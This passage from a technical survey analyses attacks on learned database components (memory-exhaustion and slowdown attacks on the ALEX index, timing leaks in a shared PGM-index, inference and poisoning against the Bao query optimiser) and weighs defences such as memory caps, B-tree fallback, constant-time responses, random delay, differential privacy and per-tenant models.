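Adding more memory hardly changes the number of copies needed, because the last insertion causes nearly all the memory growth. On the 256 GB machine with the Longitudes dataset, memory filled in about five minutes, at 0.84 GB per second.

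Two other attacks in the same paper do not need duplicates. The milder one wastes memory by pushing data nodes just past 80% occupancy, which makes ALEX move their keys into arrays a third larger. An attacker who could see the whole index increased ALEX's memory use by 13% to 33%. The other attack slows ALEX by inserting batches of consecutive keys into its largest data node. On unmodified ALEX, it cut throughput by a factor of 2.1 to 8.8 when half the requests were insertions, and by up to 12 when most were lookups. On two datasets, ALEX ran out of memory before Yang and colleagues could measure the slowdown.

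### Why the measurements disagree

Bachfischer and colleagues found that hostile keys added before the build had no significant effect on ALEX's lookup times, while the PGM-index slowed by up to 1.3 times. They attribute ALEX's resistance to its gaps, which absorb awkward keys, but they tested only 1,000 legitimate keys. Jue also found that hostile keys added before the build had almost no effect, but lookups slowed by up to 2.8 times when Jue inserted hostile keys into a running index.

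That is much less than the twelvefold slowdown, partly because Jue inserted a batch of keys, waited for ALEX to finish, and then timed lookups of the original keys. These timings leave out the splitting and retraining, which Yang and colleagues' throughput figures include. Jue's indexes were also smaller, with at most a million keys.

Jue's attack was weakest on a Facebook dataset. The hostile keys there looked well spread by value, but they fell among a small group of neighbouring legitimate keys and so affected only a small part of the index. Knowing ALEX's internal structure gave the attacker little advantage, since keys chosen without that knowledge often did as much damage by the end of the test.

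PGM-ATTACK, which also relies on keys planted before the build, can greatly enlarge ALEX's index. Sato and colleagues report that it consistently degraded performance more than the attacks designed for ALEX. This is consistent with the results of Bachfischer and Jue, who measured only lookup times. Even a large relative increase may add little memory, because the index can start out small. Ding and colleagues' index for 100 million YCSB keys had a single inner node above 1,024 data nodes. An operator should worry most about the duplicate-key attack, because it stops the database for everyone.

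### Spotting the users who cause splits

Honest insertions rarely cause splits, so a database could look for users who cause many and slow them down or block them. Jue lists monitoring the index's structure as a possible defence but did not test it.

An index normally receives a key and a record from the software above it, but not the user's identity, so the database would have to pass that down with every insertion. Even then, the split might be attributed to the wrong user. A node splits when its accumulated cost crosses a threshold, so an attacker could bring it close to the threshold and leave an honest user to trigger the split.

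Limiting how fast each user can insert does not help much, because the attack needs so few insertions. At one insertion per minute per account, 472 copies take just under eight hours from one account and 47 minutes from ten. Limiting splits is more promising, but in the duplicate-key attack nearly all the splits come from one insertion, so the limit would have to be checked between splits. A check at the end of each minute would come too late.

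This defence would harm honest users mainly through false alarms. Full nodes led to splits nearly seven times as often on Longlat as on Longitudes, so a threshold that suits one table could flag ordinary traffic on another.

### Capping memory

ALEX already caps the size of each node, and Ding and colleagues measured how the cap affects speed. Raising it made typical operations faster but the slowest ones slower, because expanding or splitting a large node takes a long time. With the 16 MB limit, 99.9% of operations finished within about 2 microseconds. A 1 MB limit would stop the array in the worked example from growing after 15 doublings instead of 19, but it would also slow typical operations, and the duplicate-key attack could still continue through downward splits.

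A memory cap on the whole index would prevent the crash. If legitimate data needs 10 GB, an operator might set the cap at 15 GB and have ALEX refuse any split that would exceed it. If the database then rejects all insertions that need more space, lookups continue, but the attacker has still stopped everyone from writing. If it accepts them without splitting, the affected nodes get slower. Separate quotas for each tenant would be fairer, but tenants share the pointer arrays, so it is unclear whose quota should count the extra memory when an array doubles.

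A more precise cap could limit the number of pointers per data node. In the worked example, the final array has about 90,000 pointers for every data node, which no sensible layout needs. This limit would be easy to check and would stop the doubling early. However, it would slow access to legitimate keys that are tightly clustered, since ALEX could no longer give them small nodes of their own. No published work has measured the effect of either this limit or a cap on the whole index in ALEX.

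### Changing how nodes split

Yang and colleagues built and tested a version of ALEX that responds to a catastrophic cost by expanding the data node instead of splitting it. This blocks the duplicate-key attack on memory and so prevents a crash. However, each expansion also retrains the node's line and copies all its keys, and the new line still fits badly. An attacker who knew the keys, or roughly how they were distributed, could therefore force one slow expansion after another, causing a slowdown that could be nearly as bad as the crash. When half the requests were insertions, throughput fell by a factor of 31 to 1,641 compared with unmodified ALEX under a legitimate workload.

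Another proposal is to retrain the inner nodes so that crowded parts of the key range get more pointers. A linear model spreads its pointers evenly over the range it covers, however it is refitted, so the inner nodes would need curved models or stored boundaries like those in a B-tree. Yang and colleagues discuss a related idea, giving each new data node the same number of keys instead of the same width of key range. This would spread duplicates across several nodes, but they warn that it undermines ALEX's design, which relies on simple inner models and on data nodes whose keys lie roughly along a line. Retraining would also slow legitimate insertions. ALEX keeps the number of pointers in each inner node to a power of two so that a split never requires retraining the nodes below, and nobody has measured how much speed would remain without that shortcut.

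Splitting at a random point instead of the midpoint is untested and looks like the weakest of these defences. It would hide the boundaries from an attacker, which helps little because the attacks barely depend on knowing them. A random cut through a range of one billion has about a one-in-a-million chance of falling inside a run of 1,000 keys, and it can never separate copies of the same key. Secret randomness protects hash tables from hash-flooding attacks by scattering the hostile keys, but an ordered index has to keep neighbouring keys together. Random boundaries would also divide the key range unequally, and ALEX needs equal shares to find a pointer with one calculation.

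Banning duplicate keys stops the duplicate-key attack. Yang and colleagues object that a general-purpose database index needs to allow them, for example to find all the orders placed on one date. A table whose keys are already unique loses nothing from the ban, but it is still vulnerable to attacks that use consecutive keys.

### Switching part of the index to a B-tree

A B-tree splits its nodes by key count, so a dense run of keys adds nodes only in proportion to the number of keys in it. ALEX could therefore rebuild a subtree as a B-tree when its pointer array grows too fast or its operations stay slow. The rest of the index would keep its speed, and the attacker could at worst reduce the affected keys to ordinary B-tree performance. The switch has to happen before the doubling of the pointer array has used much memory, and it requires copying every record in the subtree. The database also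 needs a rule for switching back that an attacker cannot use to force repeated conversions.

Nobody has built this defence for ALEX, but Ding and colleagues' benchmarks indicate what the affected users would lose. ALEX handled up to 4.1 times as many requests per second as a B+-tree, and its index was up to 2,000 times smaller. Users would lose less on irregular data, where ALEX's advantage is smaller.

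They also built a compromise that keeps the B+-tree's structure but adds a line and a gapped array to each node. It was generally faster than the plain B+-tree, though ALEX handled up to 2.9 times as many requests as the compromise did. They built it as a benchmark and did not test it under attack, but its speed suggests that an operator could keep some of the benefit of learning without ALEX's way of splitting nodes.

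### Choosing a structure with proven bounds

A worst-case guarantee is the only one of these defences that works without recognising the attack or the attacker. ALEX has a bound of its own, but it offers little protection. If a node can have at most m slots, Ding and colleagues show that it is possible to build the tree with a depth of at most

$$\lceil \log_m p \rceil$$

Here p is the smallest number of equal-width slices of the key range for which each slice's keys fit into one data node. An attacker can increase p by packing keys closely together. The proof also assumes that data nodes grow to their maximum size before they split, whereas ALEX may split a much smaller node because of its cost. Ding and colleagues say that the analysis does not provide worst-case guarantees in practice.

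The PGM-index has firmer worst-case bounds than ALEX. According to the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a PGM-index over n keys with an error limit of ε needs at most n/(2ε) segments, whatever the keys are. For 10 million keys and an error limit of 64, the maximum is 78,125 segments.

The version of the PGM-index that accepts insertions stores its keys in buckets whose capacities double (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), each with its own PGM-index. When the smaller buckets are full, the next insertion merges them into a larger one. A single insertion may therefore merge millions of keys, but the average time per insertion grows only with the logarithm of the number of keys. This holds even when an attacker chooses the insertions, because many more insertions must refill the smaller buckets before another large merge can happen.

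Deletions weaken the guarantee. The index records a deletion by inserting a marker, and the deleted key stays until a merge combines it with its marker. If a tenant inserts a million keys and then deletes them, other tenants' range queries can have to read past the leftover keys and markers. In the worst case, range query time grows with the largest number of keys the table has ever held.

Gæde, van der Hoog and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees*, removed this weakness. Their index repairs its segments after every update. For each segment, it stores the outline of the points that the line has to approximate, and shifts this outline by ε in opposite directions. One line can cover the segment exactly when the two shifted outlines do not overlap, which the index can check in logarithmic time. It keeps the segments long enough that no two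 neighbours could share a line, so their number stays within 1.5 times the minimum. (Gæde and colleagues also show that the single pass used to build a PGM-index guarantees only this factor of 1.5, not the strict minimum its designers claimed.)

Gæde and colleagues built an index whose worst-case update time is proportional to at most ε + log² n. Its memory use grows with the current number of keys, so deleted keys no longer count. For honest users, updates and rank queries are slower than with the updatable PGM-index and memory use is generally higher, mainly because the PGM-index can keep its data in contiguous arrays. After many deletions, however, the new index was considerably faster at range queries and used less memory.

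No hostile workloads were run, but the proof covers any sequence of insertions and deletions, provided that all keys are distinct integers. Duplicate keys would first have to be made unique, for example by adding a record number.

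## Timing leaks from a shared index: constant-time answers and random delay

Lookup times can vary even under a worst-case guarantee, and any variation that depends on other tenants' keys leaks information about those keys. Sato and colleagues point out that the PGM-index is open to this timing attack despite its proven bounds.

### Timing one's own keys

Schuster and colleagues demonstrated the leak on a shared PGM-index with an error limit of 1,024 positions. The attacker timed lookups of only its own keys and tried to tell which of two distributions the other tenants' keys followed.

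| Index | Lookup under one distribution (ns) | Lookup under the other (ns) | Gap (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGM-index | 191 | 142 | 49 |
| PGM-index, memory rebuilt between queries | 330 | 276 | 54 |
| B-tree | 185.2 | 185.5 | 0.3 |

The B-tree barely leaks here because its depth depends on the number of keys and hardly at all on how they are distributed. In a PGM-index, irregular keys need more segments, and enough extra segments add a level to every lookup. The added level explains only part of the timing gap, because some of the gap remained when both distributions produced the same number of levels. Keeping the number of levels constant would therefore not close the leak. Rebuilding the memory slowed both lookups but the gap remained, so the leak does not seem to depend on what earlier queries left in the processor's cache.

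The distribution of keys can be useful to know. In a table of orders indexed by time, for example, how evenly the keys are spread suggests whether trade is steady or concentrated in a few busy periods.

The experiment made the attack easier in two ways. The attacker knew both distributions beforehand and only had to choose between them, so a blind guess would be right half the time. Working out an unknown distribution would be much harder, and finding a single record harder still. The timings were also measured locally rather than over a network. *RLS Side Channels* (Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison, 2023), a study of timing leaks in conventional databases, cites earlier work that could detect differences of 150 nanoseconds over a local network and 10 to 50 microseconds over a wide-area one. A gap of 49 nanoseconds is below both. However, if the database lets a tenant look up a thousand keys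 in one request, and the gap is similar for each key, the total difference is about 49 microseconds.

### Making every lookup take the same time

A constant-time index makes every lookup take as long as the slowest one. A PGM-index would need to have a fixed number of levels and search the whole permitted window at each level, even after finding the key. If response times no longer depended on the other tenants' keys, the attacker would gain nothing by repeating the measurement.

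The objection to constant-time answers is that they erase the speed the model was added for. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2024) observes that constant-time programs are slow because fast computations have to wait as long as the slowest possible one. In the PGM experiment, stretching every lookup to 191 nanoseconds would already make the index slower than the B-tree, which took about 185 and hardly leaked, so the index's only remaining advantage would be its memory savings. The fixed lookup time would have to be even longer in practice, since some other set of keys could be slower than either of the two tested.

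A constant-time program also has to fix in advance how much data it will handle, or at least reveal an upper limit. An index therefore needs enough levels for the largest table it will ever hold, and it incurs their overhead from the start.

### Rounding response times up to fixed steps

A lower-overhead version, called bucketing, holds each response until the next of a few fixed times. With steps of 200 nanoseconds, lookups that take 142 and 191 nanoseconds would both return at 200, and lookups that take 276 and 330 would both return at 400.

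Rounding can widen the gap between two lookup times if a step falls between them. With steps of 300 nanoseconds, the 276-nanosecond lookup returns at 300 and the 330-nanosecond one at 600, so the gap grows from 54 nanoseconds to 300. An attacker might even cause this deliberately, by loading the machine until everyone's lookups slow down enough for a step to fall inside the gap.

Response times also vary between lookups. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 nanoseconds, and the steps are 200 nanoseconds apart. About a third of lookups with a mean time of 191 nanoseconds miss the first step and return at 400, compared with about one in 500 of those with a mean of 142. An attacker who makes eight lookups and guesses "slow" if any of them returns at 400 is wrong less than 5% of the time. Rounding therefore gains the defender very little, since the attacker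 would have needed two lookups without it.

Measurements on real systems show the same problem in a milder form. *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-deterministic Timing Behavior* found that the boundaries between steps could not be made sharp. This weakened the defence, but the defence still reduced the leak considerably.

Predictive mitigation adjusts the steps as it goes. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) wrapped a system in a component that delays its responses to limit how much information their timing reveals. The operator can set that limit as low as necessary, but a lower limit slows the system. *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extended the method to services with several clients. Its component predicts response times from past behaviour and then enforces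 the predictions. These can depend on any public information, so a database could, for example, keep separate predictions for single lookups and range queries.

In a small example from *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019), predictive mitigation merged ten distinguishable running times into four and made the program 39.9% slower. One observation could then reveal at most two bits instead of about 3.3. The same slowdown would raise the PGM-index's 142 nanoseconds to 199, again slower than the B-tree. Nobody has published measurements of either method on a learned index.

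### Adding a random delay

Random delay leaves the difference in place and tries to bury it in noise. The attacker's answer is to repeat the measurement. Suppose the lookup itself takes a steady 142 or 191 nanoseconds, and the system adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1,000. The attacker averages n timings and guesses "slow" if the average is above the midpoint. To be wrong only 5% of the time, the attacker needs

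$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.645 \times 1000}{49}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}500$$

A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. Doubling the noise would quadruple the number of timings needed. But a system cannot send a response before it is ready, so it would have to centre the noise well above zero. An average delay of 3,000 nanoseconds keeps nearly all the values positive, and 4,500 consecutive lookups then take about 14 milliseconds.

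An exponentially distributed delay is never negative and so needs no such shift. With a mean of 1,000 nanoseconds it is cheaper than the normal noise, but much weaker. Short delays are the most common kind, so among many timings the shortest one lies very close to the true lookup time. The attacker keeps the minimum and guesses "fast" if it is below 191 nanoseconds. That guess can't be wrong, because a 191-nanosecond lookup never returns sooner. The only possible error is a fast lookup whose delay exceeds 49 nanoseconds every time. The chance of this is e^(−49n/1000), which falls to 5% at

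$$n = \frac{1000}{49}\ln 20 \approx 61$$

Sixty-one lookups take about 70 microseconds. Meanwhile the delay has made every tenant's lookups six to eight times slower.

Both calculations assume that the underlying lookup time is steady, which makes the attack easier, but over a network it varies. Dar and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 34 microseconds for simple cloud database queries that took about 377 microseconds each. By the first formula, averaging out that much noise would take about 5.3 million queries, or a little over half an hour. In practice it would probably take longer, because changes in load last for many queries and do not average out as neatly as independent noise. The network still hinders a remote attacker more than the added delay hinders a local one.

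### Delay with a differential-privacy guarantee

Ratliff and Vadhan worked out how much delay is enough for a formal guarantee. They apply the inequality that defines differential privacy to a program's running time, given its output. This suits an index because a tenant's lookup must return that tenant's own record exactly, so only the running time needs noise.

Their method starts from an upper bound t on how much the protected data can change the running time. It then adds a delay that is most likely to be near some value μ, with a spread of t/ε on either side. Cutting the delay off at zero and at 2μ leaves a small chance that a response arrives earlier or later than the other dataset would allow. The guarantee covers this chance with the allowance

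$$\delta = 2e^{-\varepsilon(\mu - t)/t}$$

With t = 49 nanoseconds, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, μ is about 760 nanoseconds, so a lookup takes five to six times as long as before. This delay is shorter than the average exponential delay, but it still defeats an attacker who keeps the minimum timing, because delays near zero are extremely rare.

An attacker can still defeat the random delay by averaging repeated timings. The delay's standard deviation is only about 69 nanoseconds, so by the earlier formula about 22 timings are enough. The privacy guarantee covers a single timing, and the losses add up over repeated timings. If the losses are simply added, keeping the total ε at 1 and the total δ at one in a million over a thousand timings requires an ε of 0.001 and a δ of one in a billion for each timing. The average delay then rises to about a millisecond, over 5,000 times as long as the lookup. Tighter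 bounds on the total loss would allow a shorter delay, but it would still be hundreds of times as long as the lookup.

Using 49 nanoseconds for t is also optimistic. That figure is the gap between two particular distributions, but the proof needs a bound that holds for every pair of datasets the guarantee covers and every state of the machine. The PGM experiment produced times from 142 to 330 nanoseconds, depending partly on whether the memory had been rebuilt. Ratliff and Vadhan's proofs assume an idealised computer on which every instruction takes the same time. They added the method to OpenDP, a library for differentially private statistics, as a proof of concept, and state that it offers no guarantee against someone measuring physical time.

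The allowance δ is hard to eliminate. Ratliff and Vadhan's follow-up, *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025), notes that padding every run to the worst case reduces δ to zero if the dataset's maximum size is public. If the size must stay secret, a program with δ = 0 must occasionally finish as quickly on a huge dataset as on an empty one, too soon to have computed anything useful. A statistical agency might tolerate a rare useless answer, but a database can't return the wrong record. An operator who wants δ = 0 therefore has to publish a maximum table size, as with any constant-time index.

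Hiding everything a tenant owns is harder than hiding one record. In *On User-Level Differential Privacy and Timing Attacks*, Ghazi and Ratliff proved that if one user may contribute any number of records, no program can both hide that user's presence from its running time and give accurate statistics on all datasets. Even counting the users leaks, since the program has to read every record. They also showed how to convert any differentially private program into one that protects its running time too, provided there is a fixed cap on each user's records. Index lookups are not statistics of this kind, but they face a similar obstacle. Without a cap, one tenant's records could add any number of levels to the index, so no finite t would be large enough. A quota on each tenant's records would at least make the calculation possible.

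### Learned indexes that are themselves private

A database could make the index differentially private instead of delaying the responses. *Differentially Private Learned Indexes* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents such an index for encrypted cloud databases, where the adversary is the cloud provider. The provider can't read the records but can see which parts of the table each query fetches.

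They first considered adding noise during training, the usual way to make a model private. This works badly for an index because a single record shifts all the later ones and so can affect every training example in a batch. The noise has to be large enough to hide all those changes at once. By their analysis, this produces more error than existing private indexes that don't use a model.

Their solution adds the noise before training:

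1. The system counts the records for each key value, then for each pair of neighbouring values, each group of four, and so on up to the whole table. This produces a tree of counts.
2. It adds random noise to every count. One record affects only the counts on a single path up the tree, about 20 of them for a million key values, so the noise can be fairly small.
3. It estimates each position by adding up a few noisy counts, smooths the results so that positions never decrease, and fits straight-line segments to them.
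4. For each lookup, it fetches the predicted range plus a safety margin on both sides. A protected area of the processor decrypts these rows and discards the irrelevant ones.

The margin grows with (log N)^(3/2)/ε, where N is the number of key values. For a million values and ε = 1, the smallest margin the formula allows is about 89 rows on each side. If the segments have an error limit of 64, a lookup fetches about 300 unneeded rows. In return, the index stays small. Each segment takes 128 bits, so 10,000 segments take 160 kilobytes, while a private index that stores a 64-bit position for each of the million values takes 8 megabytes. These figures are calculated from formulas, because Du and colleagues analysed the design mathematically and did not measure its speed. The design handles only tables that do not change.

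Unlike ordinary private training, this design also prevents the leak through the local search. The private index alone determines how many rows the system fetches. If the system processes every row the same way, the work reveals no more than the index does.

Even so, it would not stop the attack on the PGM-index. The guarantee protects the presence of individual records but does not hide which key values exist or the overall shape of the distribution, which the index needs to make useful predictions. Noise of a hundred or so positions in a table of millions hardly disguises whether the keys are clustered or evenly spread, which is what Schuster and colleagues' attacker wanted to know. To hide that, the operator would have to add far more noise to protect each tenant's entire collection, or give each tenant a separate index.

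### Databases that leak without a model

Schuster and colleagues conclude that leakage is inherent when several parties share a learned component. But removing the component does not remove every leak, and some conventional leaks are much larger.

Row-level security in the databases PostgreSQL and SQL Server lets tenants share a table while each sees only the rows a policy permits. The database usually uses an index to find the rows that match a query, then checks the policy on each. If nothing matches, it has nothing to check and responds sooner. A tenant can therefore tell from the response time whether a forbidden row exists, even though the database never returns it.

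Dar and colleagues tested this on a table of two million hospital patients, with doctors allowed to see only patients at their own site. On a PostgreSQL database hosted by Amazon, a query for a nonexistent ID number took 377 microseconds on average, while a query for a patient the doctor was not allowed to see took 890. The attacker first timed one missing ID and one existing ID to set a threshold, then queried each target ten times and kept the shortest time. Over 24 hours of varying load, this correctly showed whether an ID existed 99.77% of the time from the same data-centre zone and 99.63% from another zone. By adding a condition on age to the query, the attacker could also learn a hidden patient's age.

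The gap is about 10,000 times as large as the one in the PGM-index, and it arises without a learned model. SQL Server leaked less, averaging 386 and 404 microseconds, because it runs part of the policy check in parallel with the query.

Conventional storage structures can also leak. Dar and colleagues describe an earlier attack on MySQL in which the attacker inserted chosen records and used slow insertions to detect when a B+-tree node had split. From these splits, the attacker could work out secret keys stored nearby. *Prefix Siphoning* (2023) recovers keys from a key-value store by exploiting the filters that the store uses to avoid unnecessary disk reads. The attack works even on uniformly random keys, and switching the filters off would slow the store considerably.

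For row-level security, Dar and colleagues found a constant-time fix that works when every key is unique. If a search finds nothing, the database checks the policy on a neighbouring row anyway and discards the result. Only unsuccessful searches get slower. Throughput fell by less than 10% when these searches made up less than 10% of queries, but it fell much further when they were common and the policy was slow to check.

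When many rows can share a key, the response time also reveals how many do. Hiding this would make a search for a rare value as slow as one for the most common value, so Dar and colleagues recommend using row-level security only with unique keys when privacy matters. Checking the policy before the search would also close the leak, but at 200 microseconds per row, each query on a table of 20 million rows would take over an hour.

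After the fix, average response times for missing and forbidden rows differed by less than 100 nanoseconds. That is negligible compared with the original gap of 513 microseconds, but 100 nanoseconds is still about twice the gap in the PGM-index. A test precise only to 100 nanoseconds could therefore pass a database whose learned index was still leaking.

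## The Bao query optimiser: separate models and private training

Response times in a shared index can reveal how other tenants' keys are distributed. If a database's query optimiser learns from everyone's queries, response times can also reveal which queries other people have run. Schuster and colleagues demonstrated this on Bao, an experimental optimiser that works with PostgreSQL.

### How Bao chooses a plan

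A database query describes the result someone wants, and the optimiser chooses the steps. Its plan specifies the order in which to read the tables, whether to use an index, and how to join the tables. Suppose a shop asks for all orders from customers in Geneva. If there are five such customers, the quickest method is to look up each one's orders in turn (a loop join). If there are 50,000, it is usually quicker to put the customers in a temporary hash table and read through the orders once (a hash join). The optimiser chooses between these methods using estimated row counts, which are often wrong.

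Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020), in *Bao*, kept the existing optimiser and trained a model to switch some of its options on and off. The right options depend on the query. Banning loop joins makes one benchmark query three times as fast and another almost 50 times as slow. Each combination of options is a hint set, and most of their experiments used 48 of them. For each query, Bao works as follows:

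1. The existing optimiser produces one plan for each hint set.
2. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take. Its inputs are the types of operation in the plan, the estimated row counts and costs, and optionally how much of each table is already in memory.
3. Bao runs the plan with the shortest predicted time and stores that plan with its measured time.
4. After every 100 queries, Bao retrains the network on the latest 2,000 stored results.

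Bao only ever sees the run time of the plan it chose. If it always trained the network that best fits its results, it might never try a faster plan that the network wrongly predicts to be slow. It therefore uses Thompson sampling, a method that chooses the network's parameters θ at random from those that are plausible given the stored results E, in other words from the distribution P(θ | E). Bao approximates this by training on a random resample of the results. From n stored results it draws n times with replacement, so the chance that a particular result appears at least once is

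$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx 0.63$$

Each new network therefore misses about 37% of the results, and successive networks try different plans.

On a 16-core cloud machine, Bao cut the time for 5,000 queries from over six hours to just over three, and the cost from $4.60 to $2.20, including training. Most of the gain came from the slowest queries. Planning takes longer, with a maximum of 210 milliseconds against 140 for PostgreSQL alone, because the optimiser has to produce many plans.

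### Inferring whether somebody ran a query

The attacker wants to know whether another user has recently run a target query. After Bao retrains, the attacker submits the query and measures its latency. Different plans often take noticeably different times, so the latency shows which plan Bao chose. Which plan Bao is likely to choose depends on whether the query was in the training data.

The timing difference is much easier to measure than the 49-nanosecond one in the PGM-index. Analytical queries can run for seconds or minutes, so a plan that takes three times as long is easy to detect even over a slow network. Hiding the difference with constant-time answers would mean making quick queries take as long as the slowest plan.

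The attacker first has to learn which plans reveal whether Bao trained on the target, for example by training private copies of Bao with and without the target and comparing the plans they choose. Some plans will seem informative by chance. If half the copies train on the target, an uninformative plan that appears in three copies has a one-in-eight chance of appearing only in copies trained without the target. The attacker therefore needs fresh copies to check a plan, and a researcher who scored the attack on the same runs used to pick the plans would overstate its success.

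How much an attacker can infer from a plan also depends on how common the target query is. Suppose a plan is nine times as likely when the target is in the training data as when it isn't. If half of all batches contain the target, seeing that plan makes it 90% likely that somebody ran the query. If only one batch in a hundred contains it, the same plan raises the probability from 1% to about 8%. An attacker who already suspects a particular query therefore learns much more than one who tries thousands of queries at random.

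Bao's design limits the attack further. The network does not receive table names or search values, so it cannot distinguish two queries whose plans have the same shape and estimates. A search for one patient's records may be indistinguishable from a search for another's. One query makes up 1% of the training data in a batch of 100, but only 0.05% once Bao has 2,000 stored results. When the attacker runs the target query as a test, that run also goes into the training data, which spoils later tests.

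An attacker may not need to run the target query. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command displays a query's plan without executing it, and in Bao's advisor mode it also prints the predicted run time and the recommended hint set. A prediction in milliseconds reveals more than a choice among a few plans, and Bao has no run to store because the query is not executed. An operator who shares Bao among tenants should restrict this output, which is useful mainly to administrators.

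Query histories can be sensitive, for example if they show that a bank is investigating a particular company. Yet *Data-Agnostic Cardinality Learning from Imperfect Workloads* (2025) states that query workloads and their row counts typically raise fewer privacy concerns than direct access to the data, and that users are more willing to share them with database vendors. The attack on Bao is a reason to doubt that sharing this information is harmless.

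### Poisoning the model with repeated queries

Bao stores only the latest 2,000 results, so a tenant who sends 2,000 copies of a short query can push out every other tenant's results. At ten queries a second, this takes just over three minutes. The next network then trains on almost nothing but the attacker's query, and its predictions for other queries are largely guesswork. If Bao wrongly disables loop joins as a result, some queries could run dozens of times slower.

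A subtler attacker could distort the measured times, for example by submitting queries that use hash joins while overloading the machine with other work. The network would then learn that hash joins are slow.

Bao recovers well from some bad choices. When Marcus and colleagues added a hint set whose plans were 100 times slower than the best ones, Bao tried it only once in a two-hour test. They also added one that gave the best plans for an hour and terrible ones afterwards. Bao used it for over 95% of queries in the first hour, then quickly stopped. In both cases, running a bad plan exposed the mistake. But if poisoning makes a good plan look slow, Bao avoids that plan and collects no evidence to correct the error, unless the random variation in Thompson sampling leads it to try the plan anyway.

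The exploit by Schuster and colleagues reads Bao's history but does not poison it. No one has measured how many repeated queries a poisoning attack would need.

Testing changes before using them would limit the damage. *HERO* (2024), which presents a rival optimiser, reports that Microsoft's production system QO-Advisor extends Bao with A/B tests and changes only one hint at a time. These precautions target accidental slowdowns, but they should also catch some poisoned decisions. *HERO* notes that the single-hint limit reduces the possible performance gains.

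In a later paper also named *Bao*, Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2021) offer another safeguard. An operator can have Bao test every hint set on an important query offline and guarantee that Bao always uses the best plan for it. This protects the query from poisoning. It should also stop the leak for that query, because the plan no longer depends on whether somebody ran the query. But the operator has to know in advance which queries matter and repeat the tests when the data changes.

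### One model per tenant

Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures separate models, quotas, private training, slower retraining or information-flow tracking as a defence for a learned optimiser. The attacks that Sato and colleagues list in their 2026 review of related work cover learned Bloom filters, sketches, cardinality estimators and index advisors, but no query optimisers. The figures below for the defences' drawbacks are therefore calculated from Bao's published design.

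The most complete defence is to give each tenant its own model and stored results. One tenant's queries then never enter another's training data, so they cannot poison that tenant's model or leave traces in it.

Memory is not a serious obstacle. From the layer sizes Marcus and colleagues give, the network has roughly 130,000 parameters, which take up about half a megabyte. The total number of training runs hardly changes either, since there is still one for every 100 queries. The main cost is slower learning. Suppose ten equally active tenants send 1,000 queries an hour between them:

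| | One shared model | Ten separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Queries reaching each model per hour | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wait for the first batch of 100 | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| Wait for 2,000 stored results | 2 hours | 20 hours |

Each tenant waits ten times as long. Small tenants wait even longer. One that sends ten queries an hour waits ten hours for its first batch and more than eight days to fill its store. Bao can use the ordinary optimiser's plans in the meantime, so these tenants benefit from learning later but are no worse off than without Bao.

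Bao's inputs describe plans without naming tables, so an operator could shorten the wait by training a starter model on public benchmark queries and giving every tenant a copy. *RELOAD* (2026) similarly transfers knowledge between workloads so that a learned optimiser improves sooner, but it aims to prevent accidental slowdowns and does not consider attackers. Training the starter model on other tenants' queries would reintroduce the leak.

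An operator could instead keep one model for each privilege level, such as one for public users and one for administrators. This leaves more training data per model, but people at the same level can still spy on one another and poison the model they share. This arrangement suits a company whose staff trust each other but whose database also answers queries from outside.

### Quotas on training data

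A quota limits how many of the stored results can come from one tenant. With ten tenants and a limit of 10 results each in every batch of 100, no tenant can dominate the model's training by repeating a query. The database still answers queries over the limit but does not train the model on them.

Quotas make the attack harder to set up, but they do not stop the leak, since one query from the victim can still influence the model. Without a quota, an attacker could send 99 of the 100 queries in a batch and so know every query but one. With a limit of 10, at least 90 come from other people, so the attacker is less certain what the batch contains. An attacker with several accounts can get round this, so the quota should apply to each paying customer rather than each login.

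This disadvantages busy tenants. If one tenant legitimately sends 80% of the queries, the remaining 20% must supply 90 of every 100 training examples. The database then needs 450 queries instead of 100 to fill a batch, so it retrains less often. The busiest tenant also gets a model trained mostly on other tenants' queries.

### Differentially private training

Of these defences, only private training would let tenants share a model while provably limiting what it reveals about each query. The usual method caps how far one training example can move the parameters in a single update, then adds random noise to every parameter.

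Du and colleagues found that private training works badly for a learned index, where one record changes the position of many others. Bao avoids that problem because a query adds a single training example, but it has very few examples for a network of its size. Suppose the noise added to each parameter has a standard deviation equal to the limit on one example's influence. Across 130,000 parameters, the noise in one update has a total length of about √130,000, or 360, times that limit. Bao uses 16 examples per update, which together can move the parameters by at most 16 times the limit, so the noise is more than 20 times the largest possible signal. Using all 2,000 stored results in every update would reduce the noise to about a fifth of the largest possible signal, which is more workable.

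Retraining makes the guarantee harder to keep. With 2,000 stored results and retraining after every 100 queries, each query takes part in about 20 training runs. If the privacy losses add up, keeping a query's total ε at 1 allows only 0.05 per run.

Thompson sampling is already random, which raises the possibility that Bao has some privacy for free. *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private* (2024) proves that, in a simpler setting with N options and normally distributed samples, a single choice is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

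$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\ln\frac{N-1}{2\delta}}$$

For 48 options and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 1.5 per choice. Adding up the privacy losses over 100 choices gives almost 150, which is no protection in practice. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2018) showed in *On The Differential Privacy of Thompson Sampling With Gaussian Prior* that an operator can reach a chosen ε by making the samples more variable. The extra loss of performance over T rounds grows in proportion to (ln T)²/ε. In a database, that loss would mean more frequent slow plans.

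Neither proof covers Bao, which uses a neural network trained on a resample. The resample includes any particular query 63% of the time, so resampling alone guarantees only a δ of about 0.63. A useful δ would be far below one in 2,000.

### Retraining less often

Retraining after every 1,000 queries instead of every 100 would cut the number of training runs each query takes part in from about 20 to 2. The attacker would have fewer chances to observe a query's effect and would know less precisely when somebody ran it. Private training would also become more practical, since each of the two runs could use an ε of 0.5.

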